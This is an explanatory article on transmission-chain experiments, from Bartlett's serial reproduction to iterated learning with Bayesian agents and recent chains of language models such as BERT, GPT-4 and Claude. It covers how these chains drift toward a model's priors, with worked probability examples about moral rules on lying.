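# Transmission Chains of Language Models and the Drift of Moral Content

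## What is a transmission chain, and why run one with language models?

A transmission chain is an experiment in which a text, a picture or a judgement passes through a series of participants. The first participant gets the original, and each later one gets only the version the previous participant produced. Psychologists have run such chains for about a century to find out what survives retelling and what replaces the parts that don't. In the last few years, researchers have also run them with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these newer chains carry moral content, such as a story about a wrong or an argument for or against a policy. Researchers use these chains to test whether the content stays stable over many rounds or drifts toward what the model tends to produce.

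### Bartlett's method

The children's game of telephone has the same structure. Players whisper a message down a line, then compare the final version with the original. Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, turned the game into a research method after the mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested it, and published the experiments in his 1932 book *Remembering*. Wagoner (2015) reconstructs the procedure in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*. A participant read a passage at ordinary speed, waited 15 to 30 minutes, and wrote it out from memory. Bartlett then gave that version to the next participant, who did the same. He called this method serial reproduction.

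Bartlett had already asked individuals to recall the same story repeatedly, in one case ten years later. At the start of his chapter on chains (*Experiments on Remembering* (1995) in the modern reprint), he explains that he moved on to them because a rumour or story reaches its final form in a group through many people's successive changes. A study of one person remembering can't show how those changes combine.

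His best-known passage was "War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale that he picked because British readers would see no obvious logic in it. At the end, a young man who has fought alongside ghosts falls down at sunrise, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. In one chain, the "something black" became a black thing that rushed out, then a thing that flew out, then the man's soul fleeing black from his mouth, then a soul that passed out of him, then a spirit leaving the world. In the last version, the man died with no mention of a spirit. Each participant made the detail only slightly more familiar, and the next had no way to know that it had been stranger before.

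Bartlett also passed arguments through his chains, which brings the method close to moral content. According to Wagoner, the arguments lost the links between their reasons and shrank to bare statements of conventional opinion, some conclusions were reversed, and many of the stories gained a moral.

Later psychologists criticized Bartlett for reporting selected cases without statistics, so nobody could tell how typical a given chain was. They also criticized his instructions. Bartlett had deliberately not stressed accuracy, because people outside a laboratory rarely aim at it, and in 1967 Gauld and Stephenson argued that his participants had been inventing material to fill gaps. When they told people to write down only what they were sure of, they found few errors, though Wagoner thinks this was partly because they defined an error narrowly. Both criticisms matter for chains of language models,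 where an experimenter can repeat a chain a hundred times from the same text with exactly the same instruction.

### Putting a model in the participant's place

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, write the model version in one line:

textᵢ₊₁ = LLM(task, textᵢ)

A human writes the starting text, text₀. In each round, a large language model (LLM) gets the latest text and a task, such as "rephrase this text without changing its meaning", and produces a new text. The task stays the same in every round, and only the new text is passed on to the next.

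*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the model, the wording of the prompt, and the settings that govern how the model picks words must stay fixed. Each new text then depends only on the current one, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. A round may include more than one call to the model, as in round-trip translation, where each round translates an English sentence into another language and back. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) uses chains of 100 rounds. Each round is a fresh call with no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt asks the model to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent.

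Unlike Bartlett's participants, who wrote from memory after a delay and so forgot some of the content, a model has the whole previous text available while it writes the next one. Any changes therefore come from the instruction, the model's own tendencies, or chance in the choice of words.

A language model computes a list of probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). In an example from Bryn Mawr College lecture slides, "mat" might have a probability of 97% after "the cat sat on the". A program writes a whole text by repeatedly picking a word from the list, adding it to the text, and having the model compute a new list.

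Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. The model first gives each candidate word w a score s(w), and the program converts scores into probabilities with the following formula, which appears in a University of Washington course:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidate words. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores 2 and 1. The first gets a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. So a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring words, and a high one spreads it more evenly. *Text Generation*, a set of teaching slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), explains that sharply peaked probabilities lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. At the limit of zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring word, which researchers call greedy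 decoding.

The decoding setting determines whether one run of a chain is enough. Under greedy decoding, the same text leads to the same next text, apart from hardware quirks, so a single run shows everything a given start will produce. With sampling, two chains that begin from identical texts soon diverge, so researchers have to run many and look at where they end up as a group. Ghafouri and Ferrara run 100 for each condition.

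The kind of model also matters. A base model is trained only to continue text. If asked to rephrase a paragraph, it may well write more instructions instead, because they are a plausible continuation. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method as fine-tuning on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the model for the kind of answer that people rate highly. Developers can tune the same base model in different ways. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies OLMo 3, whose developers made one version for explicit reasoning and another for conversation from the same starting point.

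A language model's prior is the set of tendencies it brings to a task before the input constrains it. Tuning can change this prior a great deal. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines a toy case in which models pick a number from 30 integers. In one pair of models, the base model's most likely choice was 17, with a probability of about 18%, while the tuned version chose 15 with a probability of 99.3%. Nothing in the request favours either number, so the choice reflects only the model's prior.

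### Three designs with overlapping names

The set-up described so far is a fixed-model chain, in which the text changes from round to round but the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. A new text introduced after a hundred rounds would therefore go through the same model as the first.

Iterated learning requires more of each participant, who sees examples, infers the rule or belief behind them, and then produces new examples for the next learner. Suppose a learner reads another person's verdicts on ten small lies, seven of which were judged "wrong". She estimates how strict that person's standard is and then judges ten new lies herself, and the next learner sees only her ten verdicts. Her estimate depends on the evidence and on her prior, which in this original and stricter sense means the probabilities she gave to the possible answers before she saw any evidence.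 If she expected strict standards, she may pass on eight "wrong" verdicts where she received seven. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), models of this process predict that the material a chain keeps moves toward what its learners already expected and away from the evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether a rewriting chain fits this description, because a model asked to rewrite a text is not asked to infer anything. Perez and colleagues deliberately distinguish rewriting from inference. They treat the place where a chain settles as the fixed point of a repeated operation, so they don't have to assume that language models have priors in the way that people do. However, they also give up the theory's prediction of where that point will lie.

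In a retraining loop, the models themselves change. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), a model writes 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers filter them and fine-tune a model on the result. The new model writes the next 50,000, and the loop runs for ten generations. The researchers fine-tune the same original base model each time, so only the data passes from one generation to the next and damage to the parameters cannot accumulate.

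Papers use the same terms for these different designs. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* presents its retraining loop as iterated learning, since every generation starts with the same prior. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) uses "model collapse" for the loss of variety under both repeated training and repeated generation, which involves no training. The difference matters because a fixed-model chain can run in an afternoon on a commercial model whose parameters only the company can access, but its results are not direct evidence about what the next generation of models will be like.

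### Moral framing and stance

Two things about a moral text can drift, and they can drift separately. Moral framing is the choice of considerations that a text presents as morally relevant, such as harm, fairness, liberty or disgust. Stance is the side the text takes on a stated proposition, and how strongly it takes it. Take the proposition that a town should close its centre to private cars, with six invented ways to argue about it:

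| Framing | For closing the centre | Against closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Drivers take up most of the street. Closing it gives everyone else their share. | The cost falls on people who can't afford to live within walking distance. |
| Harm | Cars injure people there every year. Closing the centre would spare them. | Some residents can't walk far. Closing the centre would leave them stuck at home. |
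| Liberty | With the cars gone, children and old people could get about on their own. | People should choose for themselves how they travel. |

A rewrite that moves a text down a column changes its framing but not its stance, while one that moves it across a row changes its stance but not its framing. Checking only whether the final text still favours closing the centre would miss a change in framing. Stance can also weaken without switching sides, as when "the town must close the centre" becomes "the town could consider closing it".

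A framing can change even when no stance is involved. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives models the same ten-round game in two wordings. One calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other frames them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. The payoffs are the same in both (3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 and 0 when one side takes advantage, 1 each when both do), and so is the instruction to maximise one's own points.

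### Why anyone would run such a chain

One reason to run these chains is practical. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe news reports that one model condenses, a second rewrites and a third reformats for another audience, so that the reader sees only the final version. Geng and colleagues expect this to become more common as model-written text spreads, because the text that models translate or rewrite will more often have come from a model. But almost all tests of language models look at a single response to a text or question that a person wrote.

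A bias that is hard to see in single responses can matter over many rounds. Suppose each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping a text's one remark about unfairness, and that a dropped remark never returns. Someone who checks twelve separate rewrites of the original text has about a 54% chance of finding the remark in all of them (0.95¹²). After fifty rounds, each rewriting the previous version, the remark has about an 8% chance of still being there (0.95⁵⁰).

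Some biases level off as a chain continues. Suppose a model rewrites a text repeatedly, and each rewrite moves the text's anger score a tenth of the way toward some middling value, so calm texts become slightly angrier and angry ones slightly calmer. After one round, 90% of the difference between two starting texts remains, and after twenty rounds, about 12%. The middling value is an attractor, a value or kind of content that a chain moves toward from many different starting points. The term comes from cultural attraction theory, which explains stable human traditions by the regular ways people alter what they pass on. Perez and colleagues describe an attractor by its position, which is where on the scale the chain settles, and its strength, which is the fraction of the starting difference that the chain erases over a stated number of rounds. The model above has a strength of about 0.88 over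 twenty rounds.

A second reason to run these chains with language models is to study human culture. Formal models of culture have had trouble representing how people change a story when they retell it. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) propose using language models as stand-ins for people, because they also change the stories they retell, perhaps in similar ways. Their software treats a chain as the simplest network, with one agent per generation, and can also link agents in a circle or connect every agent to every other.

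On the internet, many models and many people read, rewrite and republish each other's text, with different instructions each time, and some of the people go back to the original. Ghafouri and Ferrara instead pass text along a single chain, with one model and one instruction throughout, to isolate the effect of repetition. This makes the chain good for detecting a small bias, but less reliable for predicting how far that bias would spread on the internet.

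## Why would a chain of learners end at their prior?

In a transmission chain, the starting text directly influences only the first participant, but the participants' own expectations influence every round. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that in iterated learning, under certain conditions, the chance of finding a given belief far along the chain equals the learners' prior for it, regardless of where the chain started.

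All human languages share certain properties, and one traditional explanation is that people are born with constraints on which languages they can learn. Griffiths and Kalish wanted to know how a bias in individual learners becomes a property of whole languages. Their mathematics does not depend on the beliefs being languages, though, and Griffiths and Kalish suggest that legends, religious concepts and social norms should also come to match people's biases.

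### What each learner does

Call a belief the learner might adopt a hypothesis, h, and call the examples she sees the data, d. She starts with a prior P(h) for each hypothesis. She also knows the likelihood P(d|h), the probability that someone who holds h would produce exactly these data. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, her probability for h after seeing the data:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d), where P(d) = Σ P(d|h′) P(h′)

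The sum runs over all hypotheses h′, so P(d) is the overall probability of the data, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior. Dividing by P(d) makes the posteriors add up to 1.

In the theorem, the learner chooses a hypothesis by sampling from the posterior, so if she gives one hypothesis a posterior probability of 70%, she adopts it 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish defend this assumption by citing experiments in which people's choices track probabilities in much the same way. She then produces data from her chosen hypothesis for the next learner, who repeats both steps.

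Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of the prior as setting how much evidence a learner needs before she adopts a hypothesis, and they warn against reading it as inborn. Experience in other areas, memory limits and the quirks of a general-purpose learning method can all contribute to it. Griffiths and Kalish claim only that the result of learning comes close to a Bayesian calculation, not that anyone does the calculation in their head.

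### Two rules about lying

Suppose everyone in a chain holds one of two moral rules. Under rule A, a lie is wrong only if it hurts someone. Under rule B, every lie is wrong. In each round, a learner hears the previous learner's verdict on one harmless lie, adopts a rule, and gives her own verdict on another harmless lie. People who hold A answer "fine" 90% of the time and otherwise answer "wrong", because they sometimes misspeak or misjudge the case. People who hold B answer "wrong" 90% of the time. Every learner has a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. This is Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example with new labels and numbers.

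The probability of hearing "fine" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Of that, 0.72 comes from people who hold A, so a learner who hears "fine" gives A a posterior of 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973. The probability of hearing "wrong" is 0.26, of which 0.08 comes from people who hold A, so the posterior for A is about 0.308. A learner who hears "wrong", the verdict typical of B, therefore still adopts A nearly a third of the time.

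The chance that a rule passes from one learner to the next combines the two possible verdicts:

- From A to A: 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906
- From B to A: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

If the current learner holds A with probability x, the next learner holds A with probability 0.906x + 0.374(1 − x). The two probabilities are equal only when x is 0.8, which is the prior.

The chain approaches the prior quickly. If the first learner holds B, the probability of finding A over the next five rounds is 0.37, 0.57, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.77. If the first learner holds A, the probability falls from 1 to 0.81 over the same five rounds. In Perez and colleagues' terms, the attractor's position is 0.8 and its strength over five rounds is about 0.96, since only 4% of the starting difference between the two chains remains.

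The long-run share of 0.8 is how often A turns up over a very long chain, or across many chains at one late round. A single chain keeps switching, staying on A for about eleven rounds at a time and on B for about three. Kirby makes the same point about languages in the lecture slides *Simulating Language*. Languages go on changing after the probability of seeing each one has stopped changing.

### Why the prior reproduces itself

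Suppose 1,000 of these chains run side by side, and at some point the learners match the prior, with 800 holding A and 200 holding B. On average, the 800 give 720 verdicts of "fine" and 80 of "wrong", and the 200 give 20 of "fine" and 180 of "wrong". The next learners therefore hear 740 verdicts of "fine", 720 of them from learners who hold A.

Each learner who hears "fine" adopts A with probability 720/740, the posterior from Bayes' rule, so about 720 of those 740 learners adopt A. By the same reasoning, about 80 of the 260 who hear "wrong" adopt A. The total is again about 800, because around 75 chains have switched from A to B and around 75 from B to A.

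The same steps prove the result for any number of hypotheses and any kind of data. Suppose the current learner holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability, P(j).

1. The probability that she produces data d is Σⱼ P(d|j) P(j). By definition, this is P(d).
2. The next learner samples hypothesis i with probability P(i|d), so her overall probability of adopting i is Σ_d P(i|d) P(d).
3. By Bayes' rule, P(i|d) P(d) is the same as P(d|i) P(i), so the sum becomes P(i) × Σ_d P(d|i).
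4. Someone who holds i must produce some data or other, so Σ_d P(d|i) is 1, and the result is P(i).

The prior is therefore a stationary distribution, meaning that once the chain's probabilities match it, they continue to match it. The key is the third step, where the P(d) that the learner divides by is also how often those data occur in the chain, so the two cancel.

This argument shows that a chain already at the prior stays there, but not that a chain starting elsewhere reaches it. To show convergence, Griffiths and Kalish rely on a standard result about Markov chains. A chain with a finite number of states approaches a single stationary distribution wherever it starts, if it can eventually get from every state to every other and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. The lying example meets both requirements because each rule sometimes produces the other's typical verdict.

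The share of "fine" verdicts also converges. In the long run it is P(fine), or 0.74, while the share of learners who hold rule A is 0.8. An outside observer usually sees only the verdicts, and would have to know how reliably people state their rule to work out what share hold rule A.

### The chain as a Gibbs sampler

Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that statisticians already used this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, for a different purpose: to draw random samples from a probability distribution over several variables when drawing them all at once is too hard. A Gibbs sampler draws one variable from its probabilities given the current values of the others, then does the same with the next variable. After many repetitions, each combination of values appears about as often as its probability in the distribution.

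In the lying example, there are two variables, the rule and the verdict. Their joint distribution is P(d, h) = P(d|h) P(h):

| | "Fine" | "Wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Rule B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

A Gibbs sampler for this table would alternate between drawing a rule given the current verdict and drawing a verdict given the new rule. The learners take the same two steps, so the pairs of rules and verdicts in the chain settle into the proportions in the table. The table's totals for the rules are the prior.

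This gives a second way to prove the theorem, and it lets us use known results about how fast Gibbs samplers converge. By some standard measures, the distance from the target shrinks geometrically, meaning each round removes at least a fixed fraction of what is left. With two rules, that fraction is the chance of moving from A to B plus the chance of moving from B to A, here 0.094 + 0.374, or about 0.47.

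### Learners who always pick the likeliest rule

A learner could instead always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. This is arguably more sensible than sampling, because it gives her the best chance of adopting her teacher's hypothesis. Once the lying chain has settled, a maximiser would adopt her teacher's rule 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for a sampler.

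But a chain of maximisers has a different endpoint. A maximiser who hears "fine" adopts A, and one who hears "wrong" adopts B, because A's posterior is then only 0.308. The prior never changes the choice. The rule switches only when someone gives an untypical verdict, which happens 10% of the time under either rule, so A's long-run share is 0.5.

Now suppose that people's verdicts are typical of their rule only 70% of the time. A learner who hears "wrong" gives A a posterior of 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If she picks the more probable rule, she adopts A whatever she hears, and so does everyone after her, so A's long-run share is 1.0. This happens whenever verdicts are typical less than 80% of the time, the same figure as A's prior. Learners who sample from their posterior end at 0.8 in both cases.

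Suppose finally that half of the lies are harmful, and that learners know which ones. Harmful lies are wrong under both rules, so a verdict on a harmful lie is no evidence for either rule. A maximiser who sees such a verdict always adopts A, the rule the prior favours. A chain on B therefore moves to A in 55% of rounds, while a chain on A moves to B in only 5%. The table gives A's long-run share for two strengths of prior.

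| Verdicts | Prior for A | Samplers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% typical | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 90% typical | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% typical | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 70% typical | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 90% typical, half the lies harmful | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 90% typical, half the lies harmful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Maximising can erase a strong preference, turn it into unanimity, or give a weak preference and a strong one the same large majority.

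Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, used the difference between samplers and maximisers to reconcile the theorem with earlier simulations of language evolution. Those simulations had found that regular languages emerge when each learner gets only a few examples, a limit called the bottleneck, even without a strong bias toward regularity. But the theorem implies that the number of examples has no effect on where samplers end up, and that regular languages can be common only if the prior strongly favours them. Kirby and colleagues showed that if learners maximise, transmission can magnify a weak bias into a near-universal feature of language.

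The conference paper *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, modelled a language as a way of assigning four meanings to four classes of expression. Of the 256 possible languages, four are fully regular, with all four meanings in the same class. The prior favoured regularity only slightly, giving each fully regular language a probability of 0.58%, against 0.34% for each language that put every meaning in a different class. The four fully regular languages together had a prior of about 2.3%. When each learner chose the language with the highest posterior probability, those four made up about 58% of the long-run distribution with ten examples per learner, 70% with six, and 84% with three.

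A learner who sees three examples can't have seen all four meanings, so she has to fill in the rest from her prior. If she maximises, she always fills them in the way the prior favours, however slight the preference. When the preference is slight, a sampler would choose the less favoured way almost as often. In Kirby's slides, maximisers with a much weaker bias toward regularity end up in about the same place as those with a strong one, so he cautions against inferring strong innate constraints from strong patterns in the world's languages.

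For moral content too, the endpoint of a chain measures the strength of the learners' bias only if they sample. If a chain of samplers ends with rule A 80% of the time, the learners' prior for A was 0.8. But if a chain of maximisers ends with A half the time, in the version with 90% typical verdicts, the prior could have been anything from just above 0.1 to just below 0.9.

A learner can also follow a policy between sampling and maximising. She can choose a rule with the same temperature formula used for choosing words, taking the logarithms of her posteriors as the scores. A temperature of 1 gives sampling, and the limit of zero gives maximising. With a prior of 0.8 for A and a temperature of 0.5, A's long-run share is about 0.75 when verdicts are 90% typical and about 0.91 when they are 70% typical. This is only an analogy for language models, whose temperature setting acts on one word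 at a time and not on a whole belief. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model behaves like a sampler, a maximiser or neither.

### More evidence in each round

It seems natural to expect that learners who see more evidence would let the evidence, and not their prior, decide the outcome. For a single learner this is true. But more evidence also makes her more likely to adopt her teacher's rule whatever that rule is, so it slows movement away from A and movement away from B alike. For samplers, the two effects balance in the long run, because the proof holds for data of any size. These are the figures for the lying example with 90% typical verdicts, starting from a learner who holds B:

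| Verdicts heard per round | A's share after five rounds | Rounds to halve the distance from 0.8 | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | about 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.41 | about 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | about 290 | 0.80 |

With ten verdicts per round, a learner whose teacher holds B will usually hear eight or more verdicts of "wrong" and be almost certain of the rule. A chain therefore stays on B for more than 500 rounds on average. When it moves to A, it stays there four times as long, so A still accounts for 80% of rounds.

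Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in a larger simulation with 260 possible languages, where each learner saw between one and ten examples. Chains of samplers that saw more examples kept the same language for longer, but over 10,000 rounds the languages appeared about as often as the prior predicted.

For maximisers, the endpoint can depend on how many verdicts each learner sees. In the version with 70% typical verdicts and a prior of 0.8, A's long-run share is 1.0 with one verdict per round, about 0.96 with three and about 0.76 with ten, because longer samples sometimes contain enough evidence to outweigh the prior. Experimenters can therefore tell the two kinds of learner apart by varying how much each participant sees and checking whether the endpoint changes, provided they run the chain long enough to reach it.

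That last requirement is easy to miss. Five rounds are plenty in the one-verdict example but far too few in the ten-verdict one. After twenty rounds of the ten-verdict chain, A's share is still below 5%, and someone who stopped there would conclude that the learners were preserving their starting point, even though the theorem holds exactly for this chain. So a short chain that stays close to its start isn't evidence against the theorem or evidence that the learners have no bias.

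A chain never reaches the prior if people always state their rule's verdicts correctly and the two rules disagree on every case. Each learner can then identify her teacher's rule with certainty, so the chain stays on whichever rule it started with. Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks. An unlimited supply of informative verdicts would also make every rule a sink, so the theorem holds only if each learner's evidence is limited enough to leave some doubt. The doubt can come from errors or from cases on which the rules agree, and a small amount will do given enough time.

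### Where else the theorem fails

The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior, P(h). If the learners' priors differ, the chain has no common prior to settle at. The result may not be a simple average of their priors either, since the simulations in *When extremists win* suggest that the learners with the most extreme biases distort the outcome.

Learners must also be right about how others produce data, because P(d) cancels in the proof only if the learner's likelihoods match what people actually do. Suppose verdicts are typical 70% of the time but everyone believes the figure is 90%. Learners then read too much into each verdict. They take a stray "wrong" as strong evidence for B, and A's long-run share falls from 0.8 to about 0.69. This share still doesn't depend on where the chain started, but it now reflects the learners' mistaken belief as well as their prior.

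Finally, each learner must learn from a single teacher. Griffiths and Kalish extend the theorem from single-file chains to a very large population in which each learner picks one teacher at random. In that population, the share of people who hold each hypothesis converges to its prior probability. Griffiths and Kalish assume that no hypothesis makes its holders more likely to become teachers, so the extension wouldn't apply if, for example, people who hold rule B attracted more pupils.

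A population can end up far from its prior when each learner's evidence comes from several people. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated an infinitely large population of samplers with two possible grammars, one with a prior of 0.6. Each learner heard three utterances, with a 5% error rate. When all three came from one speaker, the share of the grammar with the higher prior settled at 0.6, as the theorem predicts. When each came from an independently chosen speaker, one grammar took over almost entirely. The grammar with the higher prior reached about 98% if the two began with equal shares, but lost to the other if its initial share was below about 45%.

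With several teachers, the starting point has a permanent effect because of a kind of conformity. Suppose a learner hears two utterances typical of one grammar and one typical of another. She assumes that all three come from a single grammar and that one is an error. At a 5% error rate, the majority grammar is 19 times as likely as the minority one to have produced this sample. She therefore adopts the majority grammar far more often than its two-thirds share of the utterances, and the majority grows in the next generation.

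In this setting, the amount of evidence each learner sees affects where samplers end up too. When the favoured grammar had a prior of only 0.51 and starting shares were equal, it ended at 51% with one utterance per learner, 55% with two, and 98% with three. Smith concludes that it is potentially unsafe to infer learners' biases from how common each language is in a population, or to predict a population's behaviour from laboratory chains.

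This result comes partly from Smith's assumption that learners must pick a single grammar and don't consider that several speakers might have produced what they heard. He suggests that learners who allowed for several speakers might end up back at the prior.

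## Do language models behave like the learners in that theory?

In experiments so far, chains of some language models on some tasks have converged to the same distribution regardless of where they started, as the theorem predicts for learners who sample from their posterior. Others have behaved more like learners who choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, or like neither.

### Filling in blanks with BERT

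In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) built a chain that is close to a Gibbs sampler by design. BERT is an older language model trained to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. At each step, a program blanks out one randomly chosen word in a sentence, BERT assigns probabilities to possible replacements, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out". After enough steps, the starting sentence has no influence, and the chain produces each sentence in proportion to how readily BERT's probabilities lead to it. Yamakoshi and colleagues call the resulting distribution of sentences BERT's prior.

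A true Gibbs sampler takes all its probabilities from one joint distribution, like the table of rules and verdicts in the lying example. BERT learned to fill each blank separately, and its training doesn't force the answers to be consistent with one another. So if the program blanks words in a fixed order, the endpoint can depend on that order. Choosing the blank at random removes this dependence, and by an earlier theorem the endpoint then approaches the true distribution of the training text as the training data grow.

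Some chains also got stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", each of the three words was unlikely to change while the other two stayed. Some chains repeated a single sentence for 5,000 passes in a row. Yamakoshi and colleagues gave each chain a 0.1% chance per pass of starting again from a blank sentence.

They then compared 5,000 sentences from the chains with sentences of the same length from BERT's training text. The correlation between word frequency ranks in the two sets was 0.75. A second procedure used the same BERT probabilities but accepted or rejected each change according to a score for the whole sentence, and its correlation was 0.48. So the same model, with fixed parameters, reached different endpoints depending on the rule for passing the sentence on.

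Even the better endpoint differed from the training text, with more nouns and names, fewer verbs and prepositions, and slightly simpler sentences. When 1,016 English speakers rated sentences for naturalness from 0 to 100, short sentences from the chains scored about 10 points below Wikipedia's, and the gap was larger for longer sentences. One low-rated sentence was "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Ratings fell steadily as a chain moved away from its original human sentence.

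### Eliciting GPT-4's priors

To learn what sentences a model like GPT-4 finds likely, researchers can simply let it write. A prior over beliefs is harder to get at. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to reach it with a fixed-model chain in which GPT-4 learns only from what is in its prompt (in-context learning). For men's lifespans, the chain works like this:

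1. A program draws a man's current age at random, with a starting upper limit of 150.
2. GPT-4 reads the age and predicts how long the man will live, as a single number.
3. The program draws a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, because someone who meets a man by chance could meet him at any point in his life.
4. GPT-4 reads the new age, and the cycle repeats for 12 rounds.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains at temperature 1 and treated the last round's answers as samples from GPT-4's prior. GPT-4 did only half of the learner's job, because a program generated the data by a rule the researchers chose. The theorem applies only if GPT-4 interprets the data as if that rule had generated them.

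They used four kinds of task:

| Task | What GPT-4 reads | What it estimates | Rounds to converge, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | How many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a protein, and how many of 16 with it | How often the gene comes on by itself, and how strongly the protein switches it on or off | 7 to 8 |
| Proportion | Heads in 10 coin flips | Heads in another 100 | 1 |
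| Everyday quantities | A partial amount, such as a man's current age | The total, for lifespans, film takings, poem lengths, Pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times | 2 to 11 |
| Speculative events | The year of an earlier milestone | The year of the event | 5 to 9 |

In the causal task, suppose GPT-4 estimates that the gene comes on by itself in 30% of fragments and that the protein would switch it on in 70% of the fragments where it is otherwise off. The program then switches the gene on with probability 0.3 in each unexposed fragment and 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 in each exposed one, and passes the new counts to the next round.

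Psychologists had earlier run the same chains with people, and Zhu and Griffiths report that GPT-4's endpoints resemble the human ones. They compared the two by eye because the older papers gave the human results only as figures. The peaks matched for everyday quantities. The largest difference was in the reigns of the Pharaohs, which GPT-4 predicted more accurately. People overestimate these reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt.

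They also checked the causal task numerically, by using the chain's endpoint as the prior in a Bayesian model and testing how well that model predicted GPT-4's answers to new causal questions. For proteins that switch a gene on, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the chain's prior had a higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72), but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error (0.26 against 0.27). Zhu and Griffiths take this as success, but it's weak support because the uniform prior did nearly as well.

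GPT-4 usually declined to predict the speculative events when asked directly. The chain gives it a year for one milestone, such as human-level AI, and asks for the year of the next, such as superhuman AI. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These figures depend heavily on the program's rule, which draws the year of the earlier milestone at random from the years between 2024 and the last prediction. The rule is well justified for estimating the lifespan of a man met by chance, but it has no justification for predicting technological milestones.

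These early results come from one model, which OpenAI released in 2023. Researchers have since questioned the coin results most.

### A U-shaped curve without a prior

In the coin chains, GPT-4's estimates moved toward the extremes, and most chains ended with an estimate that the coin nearly always lands heads or nearly always lands tails. Human chains had produced the same U-shaped distribution. If this distribution is read as a prior, it is a strange one, because it implies that most coins are heavily biased.

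Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such belief would produce it too. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it has seen, so that 7 heads in 10 flips becomes 70 in 100. The program then flips a coin with a 70% chance of heads ten times, and may get 8 heads, or 6. The estimate drifts at random until a round produces 10 heads or none. From then on the model answers 100 or 0, and every later round repeats that result.

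The expected change in the estimate is zero each round, so its average over many chains stays the same. If every chain starts from 3 heads in 10, then 30% of chains end at all heads and 70% at none. This distribution of endpoints is U-shaped, but it reflects only the starting point and chance, not the model's expectations. The U shape also forms quickly. For a coin that starts out fair, the chance that two flips come out different is 50%, and on average this chance falls by a tenth of its value each round, to about 14% after 12 rounds. The same doubt applies to the human chains, since people who report the proportion they saw would produce the same curve.

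Cui and Yu's test follows from this. A chain of samplers ends in the same place wherever it starts, and a chain of copiers doesn't, so they varied the starting number of heads from 0 to 10 and compared the endpoints. They ran the coin task on six models at temperature 1:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails, in proportion to the starting heads | Yes |
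| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Bell shape around 50% heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Skewed toward few heads | No |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly toward the tails end | Avoids all heads, the mirror image of GPT-4o |

GPT-4o-mini matches the copier almost exactly. A temperature of 1 doesn't prevent this if tuning has put nearly all the probability on one answer, as it did for the number 15 in the earlier toy case.

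GPT-4o is harder to classify. Its chains end in the same place from every start, which looks like sampling, but they end at a coin that always lands heads. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o avoids predicting zero heads, so a chain can leave the tails end but not the heads end. Over the chain, this slight bias against answering "0" becomes near certainty about heads. They attribute this to the procedure rather than to a belief about coins.

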